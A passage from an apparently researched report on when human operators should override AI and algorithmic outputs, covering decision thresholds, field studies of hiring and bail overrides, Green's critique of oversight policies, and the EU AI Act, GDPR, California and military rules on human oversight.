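| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% | 96.05% |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 10 and a wrongful override costs 1 | 5,000 | 1,950 | 3,095 |

Reviewer A lowers overall accuracy, because she corrects 400 labels but makes 950 correct ones wrong. B raises it slightly, correcting 200 and making 95 wrong. But if missing a disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit to a specialist, A is much better than B, and B is still much better than no review. A becomes the better reviewer when a missed error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a wrongful override.

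*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she detects errors, from her response bias, or how readily she reports them. Sensitivity, usually measured as d′, is almost the same for A (2.12) and B (2.07), but B needs stronger evidence before she overrides a label. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit of A's approach by asking B to override on weaker evidence.

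A high catch rate alone is weak evidence of sensitivity, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers of AI recommendations, counts the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they reject. It also records whether the overseer names the actual fault, because one that rejects often will reject some wrong recommendations by chance.

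About 70 percent of the labels that A overrides are right, but her overrides are still worthwhile because the other 30 percent exceeds the threshold of 1/11, or 9 percent. Overriding an output that is probably right can thus be justified when accepting a wrong output would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. Doctors reason in the same way about treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

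### Holding a case for a further check

An operator who can neither accept nor reject an output with confidence may be able to hold the case and find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor facing this choice. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and order a test between them.

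In the scan example, the two thresholds come from comparing accepting and overriding with a further check. Suppose a second radiologist can settle whether a label is wrong, and this check counts as a loss of 0.3 on the same scale. If P is the probability that the label is wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of 10 × P, which is lower than the check's only if P is below 3 percent. Overriding has an expected loss of 1 − P, which is lower than the check's only if P is above 70 percent. A reviewer should hold every case in between for the second radiologist.

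If A held her 1,350 suspicious scans instead of overriding them, the total cost would fall from 1,950 to 1,405. B would save almost nothing by holding, because about 68 percent of the labels she rejects are wrong, which is close to the upper threshold. A less reliable check would narrow the range in which holding is worthwhile, and a check that cost more than 0.91 would never be worthwhile in this example. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* describes the opposite error, in which doctors test too little because they treat a graded test result as a plain yes or no.

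Berger and colleagues tested one kind of further check. A person and the AI judged each case separately, and when they disagreed, a second person who also hadn't seen the AI's answer decided. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person, but it needed the second person in 20 to 50 percent of cases. The second person rejected only 47 percent of the wrong AI answers in dispute, compared with 80 percent for people who saw the advice directly. On these figures, the gain disappears once a missed error is about twice as harmful as a wrongful override, even without counting the cost of paying the second person.

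Holding also does harm when the case gets worse in the meantime. In the United States, donated kidneys are offered to patients in a fixed order of priority, and a kidney deteriorates while the search goes on. Offering it out of order may save it, but passes over patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) treats an unnecessary departure from the order as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in it. By the threshold formula, departing is then right if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the normal order will fail to place the kidney early.

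Their system acts only if its whole range of uncertainty about that chance lies on one side of the threshold. It decided on 93.5 percent of the 21,574 kidneys in the test data and deferred the other 6.5 percent. In the study, a more complex model decided the deferred cases, so the results don't show how well surgeons would have decided them.

### When the numbers are uncertain

A single error rate can hide large differences between kinds of case. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 scans are of adults, with 2 percent of the labels wrong, and 1,000 are of children, with 32 percent wrong. The overall rate is still 5 percent. A sign with an L of 8 then means a 14 percent chance of an error in an adult's scan and a 79 percent chance in a child's. A reviewer who uses the overall rate will overestimate the chance of an error for adults and underestimate it for children.

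Losses are harder to settle, because people disagree about whose to count. The 89 percent threshold for the refused loan is based only on the bank's losses. Adding a loss of 6,000 euros in sales for the baker would lower the threshold to 62 percent. Medical researchers have not resolved this problem in half a century of work on treatment thresholds. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine when to treat, and notes that the answer varies with how much weight doctors and patients give each risk.

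The operator's own interests can also distort the threshold. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra penalty if she departs from a recommendation and is wrong. If a reviewer of the scans expects a reprimand that feels as bad to her as four unnecessary specialist visits, her threshold rises from 9 to 33 percent, and she will accept labels that the hospital would want her to reject. Conversely, in the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who expect a penalty for relying on AI keep their own answer even when they think the AI's is more likely to be right.

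Operators also rarely know P. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) observes that users often cannot verify an output independently, and suggests telling them when a system is unreliable in a specific case. Even the error rate takes work to establish. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's model of checking AI drafts, gives an example in which checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

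But a rough estimate is often enough. An operator who can say only that P is between 20 and 60 percent should override if the threshold is 9 percent and accept the output if it is 89 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, her estimate is too rough to decide the case, and she should hold it for a check if one is practical. If not, the deployer has to decide in advance whether the model's output or the operator's judgement prevails.

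## Whether overrides improve decisions in practice

The threshold formula shows when an operator should override a model. Field studies examine whether people's actual overrides help, by comparing the results with what would probably have happened otherwise. In large studies of hiring managers and bail judges, overrides were associated with worse results on average, although a small group of judges did better than the tool they overrode.

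### Hiring managers and a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whoever they wanted. The researchers measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

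The test itself was useful. Workers hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it. The two groups could be compared because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places.

A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Some pools allow more exceptions than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions in each pool by the highest number possible. This exception rate averaged 22 percent. Among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions than colleagues at the same location hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with 6 to 7 percent shorter stays.

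This alone doesn't prove the exceptions were mistakes, since a manager might have rightly preferred a yellow applicant to unusually weak green ones. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Once hired, green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 14 percent longer than the red one, and yellow applicants stayed 12 percent longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4 percent longer, and that estimate is uncertain.

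The study's biggest weakness is that its data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looks the same in the data as a manager who ignored the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened. The study also can't show what banning overrides would have done, because no firm banned them and it could only compare managers who overrode the test more with managers who overrode it less.

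### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. A tool added up points for facts such as a defendant's age and earlier arrests, then recommended releasing or detaining the defendant until trial. The judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 12 percent of cases where it recommended release and 54 percent where it recommended detention, or 18 percent overall.

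The law required the judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, low. A strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so the study compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the study compared that decision with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores.

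But the judge had detained some of those 80, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this from other judges' cases because the court assigned cases more or less by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone with scores in the relevant range, so their cases show roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the judges who released the largest share.

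Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent, or about six judges, did better.

These estimates depend on the extrapolation, though other methods of extrapolating gave similar results. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend partly on where the police look. Counting only missed court dates, which don't have this problem, gave a similar result.

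### Evidence from other courts and from medicine

Results from other courts are less striking. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal justice, including the first randomised field trial. In that trial of 1,891 cases, judges received a tool's recommendation in some cases but not others. They followed 70 percent of the recommendations, yet their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without a recommendation. An analysis of the same trial found that the judges alone made fewer errors than the tool would have, because the tool was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

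This doesn't contradict the finding about the 62 judges, because the tools were different and overriding a worse tool is more likely to help. In addition, the trial tested the effect of showing judges a recommendation, not the effect of allowing them to override it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the use of risk tools was associated with small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so this is weak evidence that judges with tools do better than judges alone. It does not show whether the judges' overrides contributed to the reductions.

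A doctor deciding whether to follow a guideline faces much the same choice as an operator deciding whether to override an AI model. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, which found that differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

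### Adjusted forecasts

Businesses often let employees adjust the forecasts and orders that software produces. According to research reviewed by Chen and colleagues, an adjustment can make a forecast more accurate if the software's forecast is poor or if the employee has important information that the software lacks. The benefit varies greatly with the context. In one field experiment, merchants who changed the advice of a central planning system reduced profits overall but increased them for products in their growth stage, which had little sales history for the software to learn from.

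The size of an adjustment matters as well as its direction. Suppose software predicts that a bakery will sell 100 loaves on Saturday, and the baker raises the forecast to 140 because of a street festival. Her figure is closer to the truth only if she sells more than 120. If she sells 115, she was right that the festival would increase sales but still made the forecast worse. With F as the software's forecast, A as the adjusted one and y as the actual result, an adjustment improves accuracy only when

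(y − F) / (A − F) > 1/2

Her adjustment therefore improves the forecast only if the change needed was more than half as large as the change she made. A small adjustment meets this condition more easily but achieves little. Raising the forecast from 100 to 102 loaves reduces the error by two loaves at most, and if sales normally vary by 15 loaves either way, it is almost as likely to increase the error. A large adjustment can improve the forecast much more, but the baker needs to know how much bread people buy at a festival, not just that there is one.

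### Older tools and language models

The hiring test and the bail tool date from the 2010s, and neither is a language model. Their age matters less for predictions based on a few recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, possibly because a person's age and criminal record contain few complicated patterns. The bail tool's simple points system predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges who override a newer tool that uses the same facts might therefore do no better or worse than the judges who overrode this one.

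The results are much weaker evidence about language models that draft reports and agents that carry out tasks. Researchers can count how many released defendants miss a court date, but they seldom have an outcome that shows whether rewriting a paragraph helped. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores for their review partly because the outcomes are comparatively clear, and they exclude document generation and legal research. The bail study's 90 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people make a chatbot's work worse when they correct it.

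### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

The judges who beat the bail tool overrode it about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information that the tool ignored, such as a pretrial officer's notes. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

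Information that the model lacks is therefore useful only if it helps to predict the outcome. The loan officer may learn at an interview that the baker has signed a large supply contract, and may notice that she seems nervous. The credit model has neither piece of information, but only the contract is a good reason to expect repayment.

Many of the judges were also inconsistent. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the bail tool. Such a model reproduces a judge's usual pattern and leaves out variation that has other causes. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so their departures from the pattern must have reflected something useful. The less skilled judges would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual pattern, since the imitation outperformed them.

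Some of this inconsistency came from dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk, but misconduct did not detectably change.

Operators often get this kind of one-sided feedback. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn whether their exceptions had worked. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people predicted reoffending relatively well in studies that told them the outcome immediately after each case, and considerably worse in studies that did not. Other differences between the studies may have contributed, and a real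 court or bank must wait months for an outcome. Still, an operator who never learns what happened after her overrides cannot tell which of her reasons were good.

Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the election, then returned to their usual practice soon after it. Misconduct by defendants barely changed.

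A recommendation can also influence people beyond the information it contains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, because she can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. These consequences are the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Field studies of overrides can easily miss this effect, because no override is recorded when a person accepts an output against her own judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a model should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which leaves the person free to act on what she knows.

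### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments should stop relying on overrides to make their algorithms safe. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". In his view, most research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the employee who is free to override the algorithm. The agency can also blame that employee if something goes wrong.

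Green's clearest example is a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they put such a system into use.

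Courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless.

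He also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. If people must override an algorithm often before anyone will trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Reviewers who must disagree regularly to prove they are working will also make wrongful overrides, especially if the algorithm is good.

Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, moves the scrutiny to the time before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency first has to justify in writing that the algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the technology became. For the rest, the role of the algorithm depends on how much the decision requires human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests:

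| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that they can oversee it, preferably testing lay people first and then practitioners. The agency must also plan how to monitor them after launch. The public or an elected body then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for cities is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

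The hiring and bail studies support Green's doubts about open-ended discretion, but his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. In the Allegheny County study, which he acknowledges, hotline workers compensated for many faulty scores. His point about legitimacy holds even if people are good at catching errors, because an unjust use of an algorithm remains unjust after a reviewer corrects its mistakes.

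Green offers no evidence that councils choose algorithms well, and testing before launch can't reveal faults that appear only in live use. The false zeros in Allegheny County were discovered only after launch, so an agency that had followed his procedure would still have needed people who could reject a score.

### Aims that the model does not measure

Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired people with higher output per hour. Defenders of overrides can object that studies of how long workers stay measure the wrong thing, because a manager might accept that a worker will leave early if she expects him to be unusually productive. The output data covered about a quarter of the workers and only six of the firms, but they were precise enough to rule out more than a very small benefit.

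The reply is also weak for bail, where the law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results therefore don't seem to depend on some judges accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence.

The case for overrides is stronger in sentencing, where judges may also consider deterrence and just punishment. A tool that predicts reoffending doesn't measure either, so a judge who departs from its advice may be right even if more people reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a sentencing tool in Virginia, where judges' departures towards leniency were related to the defendant's age, marital status and employment. Some of these departures may reflect legitimate aims. However, departures were also associated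 with longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests bias. An aim that the model leaves out can justify an override only if the person overriding it is allowed to pursue that aim.

### Skilled people hidden in the average

The bail study confirms that an average can hide skilled reviewers. If the city had banned overrides, it would have lost the benefit of the judges who outperformed the tool. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who were skilled, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them.

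Each judge had about 610 cases on average and released about 500 of the defendants. With a misconduct rate of 16 percent, a rough calculation shows that chance alone can easily move a judge's rate by 3 percentage points in either direction. That is more than the 2.4 points by which the judges fell short of the tool on average, so one judge's record may not be enough to tell whether that judge did better or worse than the tool. A bank whose loan officers each override 50 scores a year would have even less evidence about each officer.

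A deployer also cannot find skilled people by choosing its most senior staff or those who override least, since neither experience nor override rate distinguished the skilled judges from the others. It might do better to teach everyone what the skilled people do. For example, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when they set bail, but they did not test whether this works.

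### Rare, large failures

Another reply is that overrides mainly serve to prevent disasters, which ordinary field studies seldom contain. If a catastrophic fault affects one case in 50,000, a sample as large as the bail study's has a 47 percent chance of including none. Even one such case would hardly change the average. So an organisation might lose a little on most of its overrides and still gain overall if one of them prevents a very large loss.

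Overrides improve decisions only if people notice when the model is wrong, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Allegheny hotline workers often did, whereas the Detroit police acted on a false match. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The power to override offers little protection against rare failures if the people who hold it have no independent way to detect them.

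The possibility of disaster also justifies some overrides better than others. It supports letting the loan officer reject a score based on an income of 420 euros, and letting somebody suspend the model when its data import drops zeros, because in both cases a person can show what has gone wrong. It gives much less support to letting the officer replace a forecast because of a feeling about the applicant, which is closer to what most of the bail judges and hiring managers seem to have done.

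## What the law requires of an override right

Most laws on human oversight require that somebody be able to override a model, but they give little guidance on when that person should do it. A bank can therefore comply without telling its loan officer how to handle a doubtful score.

The baker's application may fall under three sets of EU rules at once: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the capital rules for banks. A Californian employer that uses software to choose among applicants must follow the state's privacy rules. The US armed forces have a directive on autonomous weapons.

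### What Article 14 of the AI Act lets a person do

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness, ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. The bank's model is high-risk if the baker borrows in her own name, because the Act's list refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons, not companies. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

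The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do. The first two, which prepare her to judge an output, are to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice anomalies and to remain aware of automation bias.

She must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If her screen shows "band 5", she needs to know whether 5 is the best band or the worst, and roughly how many borrowers in it default. But she can understand the scale perfectly and still not know that the model read the baker's income as 420 euros. Her claim to see that figure rests more on the first item in the list, since she can hardly detect an anomaly in data that the software doesn't show her.

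Under the fourth item, the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider who let people change a score only when the software had flagged it as uncertain would probably fall short of this requirement. However, the whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider some room to argue that a particular power is unnecessary. The Act also doesn't define "disregard", "override" or "reverse".

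Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement matters most for agents. For example, it is unsafe to halt an agent that is transferring money after it has debited one account but before it has credited the other. The provider therefore has to work out in advance where the agent can safely stop.

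### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This reverses the usual default, under which the score stands if the loan officer does nothing. The match has no effect unless both checkers act.

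Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches and rightly confirms 90 percent of true ones. If their judgements are independent, both will confirm only 9 percent of false matches and 81 percent of true ones. The rule thus accepts more wrongful overrides in exchange for fewer missed errors, which makes sense if acting on a false match would jail an innocent person. The benefit shrinks if the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it. Under Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, both checkers may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person using the system.

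The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not apply in cases like the Detroit arrest, where police acted on a false facial recognition match. Where it does apply, it doesn't specify what the checkers should compare or how sure they must be.

### Who must have the authority

Article 14 provides the technical ability to override, and Article 26 adds permission to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An officer who may only ask her team leader to change a score does not have this authority, although the team leader might have it. The Act doesn't explain what "support" includes, but regulators' advice on reviewers' working conditions partly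 does.

Not everyone who works with an output needs the authority to override it. The bank could give that authority to a small review team instead of its loan officers, provided that the team actually oversees the system. An officer who found a missing zero would then depend on the team to override the output.

The Act defines "operator" differently from this report. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the term means a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The loan officer, who is the operator in this report's sense, appears in the Act only as a natural person to whom the deployer assigns oversight.

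Article 27 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires public bodies and deployers of certain credit and insurance models to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Their written assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, and they must notify the supervising authority of the results. This comes close to requiring a written override right, but a bank could describe its review team in detail without stating any grounds for overriding a score.

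### A power without a test

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a test for when to override a score. An officer who is 15 percent sure that a score is wrong has the same power to override it as one who is 95 percent sure. The articles also do not require her to override a score that she knows is wrong. Their duties bind companies and public authorities, not individual employees, although her employer may discipline her for letting the score stand and other laws may make the bank liable.

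Lawmakers have good reason not to set a single threshold. In the earlier loan example, the officer needed to be 89 percent sure before overriding a refusal but only 11 percent sure before overriding an approval, so any single figure would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. The Act could still have required each deployer to set its own test, but it doesn't expressly do so.

The test may instead come from the provider. Article 14(3) lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a dosing system require hospitals to reject any dose based on a weight that differs from the ward's record, a hospital has to organise its work so that this happens.

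The Act does create a duty to act when the system as a whole may be dangerous. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to consider that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions, must inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority and suspend its use. The threshold is low, because a reason to suspect such a risk is enough. A hospital that discovers its dosing software dropping zeros from patients' weights can't keep using it and correct each dose by hand.

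Under the same paragraph, banks fulfil the duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so banks still appear to have the duty to suspend.

### When the duties begin

As of October 2026, neither article is binding yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it did not change their wording. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

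The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to systems that the Act lists by their use in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and remote biometric identification.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI that is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, as with some medical devices.

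Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a credit model on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, later units of the same type and model are also exempt if at least one was on the market by then. A bank could therefore still be using such a model in 2035 without Article 14 or 26 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

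The amendment also allows exceptions for products. Where other EU safety law already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Machinery leaves the Act's main regime altogether, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. These must cover Article 14 but need not cover Article 26. The machinery rules would then require a factory robot to have a means of human oversight, but the duty to assign someone with authority to use it would have to come from elsewhere.

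### When a score is already a decision

The AI Act does not replace the GDPR, which already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

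Here the person affected holds the right, and somebody at the organisation must be able to respond to it. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If the baker complains about an automatic refusal, the bank must have someone reconsider it, but that person need not reach a different result.

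In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for banks to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

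The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't taken the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was produced.

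An officer's formal power to override a score is therefore not enough to keep it outside Article 22, which depends on how the bank uses the score. The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and an override rate could not settle the matter alone, because an officer may agree often only because the score is accurate. A bank that wants to rely on her judgement needs evidence that she weighed other information, not just that she sometimes disagreed.

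It is also less clear how the judgment applies to a bank that builds its own model. The score and the refusal then come from the same organisation, so the baker has one place to ask for an explanation, and the gap that concerned the Court is smaller. But a bank whose officers just pass on the model's refusals would still struggle to show that those refusals were not based solely on automated processing.

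In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package on digital law. Anyone drafting an override right should check whether that proposal has become law.

### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations address a similar question in more detail. They cover automated decision-making technology, whether or not it is AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* describes this as any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business has extra duties when it uses the technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job, housing or healthcare.

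A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. Under section 7001(e) of the regulations, the person involved must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception, because a business that meets these conditions avoids the rules on automated decisions.

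Suppose a recruiter receives a ranked list of 200 applicants and invites the top 20 without opening the other files. She has the authority to invite number 150, but she has not analysed his file, so her firm has probably rejected him without human involvement, even if the software has an override button. The AI Act, by contrast, mainly requires that a person have the power to override the system, and it doesn't prescribe a review of every output.

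California doesn't require the recruiter to overrule the software, or the firm to involve her. If the firm lets the software decide, it must tell applicants beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if applicants can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

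A careful reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software meets California's conditions, which concern what the reviewer does. But the SCHUFA judgment concerns how far the result depends on the score, so in Europe her employer might still have to argue that its decisions don't draw strongly on it.

### Overridden credit ratings

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is narrower than these laws but much more specific about overrides. It applies to banks whose supervisor permits them to use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. The ratings sort borrowers into grades or pools by risk, and the article covers human judgement that overrides the inputs or outputs of that process.

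Before anyone overrides a rating, the bank must document the situations in which staff may do so and who approves it. It must record each override and the people responsible. Afterwards, it must analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, including a separate assessment for each person responsible.

The article thus requires a bank to specify much of what an override right should contain: who may override which outputs, on what grounds and with whose approval. The bank still chooses the grounds. The article's wording would allow a policy that lets officers raise a rating for "good character", although a supervisor might object.

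Article 174 of the same Regulation gives some indication of what counts as good grounds for an override. Where a bank uses statistical models, people must review the ratings to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses. They must also take into account relevant information that the model did not consider, as in Meehl's broken leg example. But the article sets no standard for how decisive that information must be before the rating changes.

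Analysing the results is harder than the article implies. Like the bail judges, the bank gets one-sided feedback, because if it refuses a loan after an officer has worsened the rating, there is no loan to analyse. The assessment for each person will also often rest on few cases. US bank supervisors have covered the analysis of overrides in their own guidance.

### Human judgement over the use of force

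The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current text dates from January 2023.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every situation. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions. A commander may exercise her judgement by deciding where and for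 how long to activate the weapon, and then have little chance to override its choice of a particular target.

The directive sets no test for when to stop an attack, but it refers to rules that do. The US Department of Defense requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Of the rules considered here, this comes closest to a duty to override a single wrong result, but it applies only when the error is apparent. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol.

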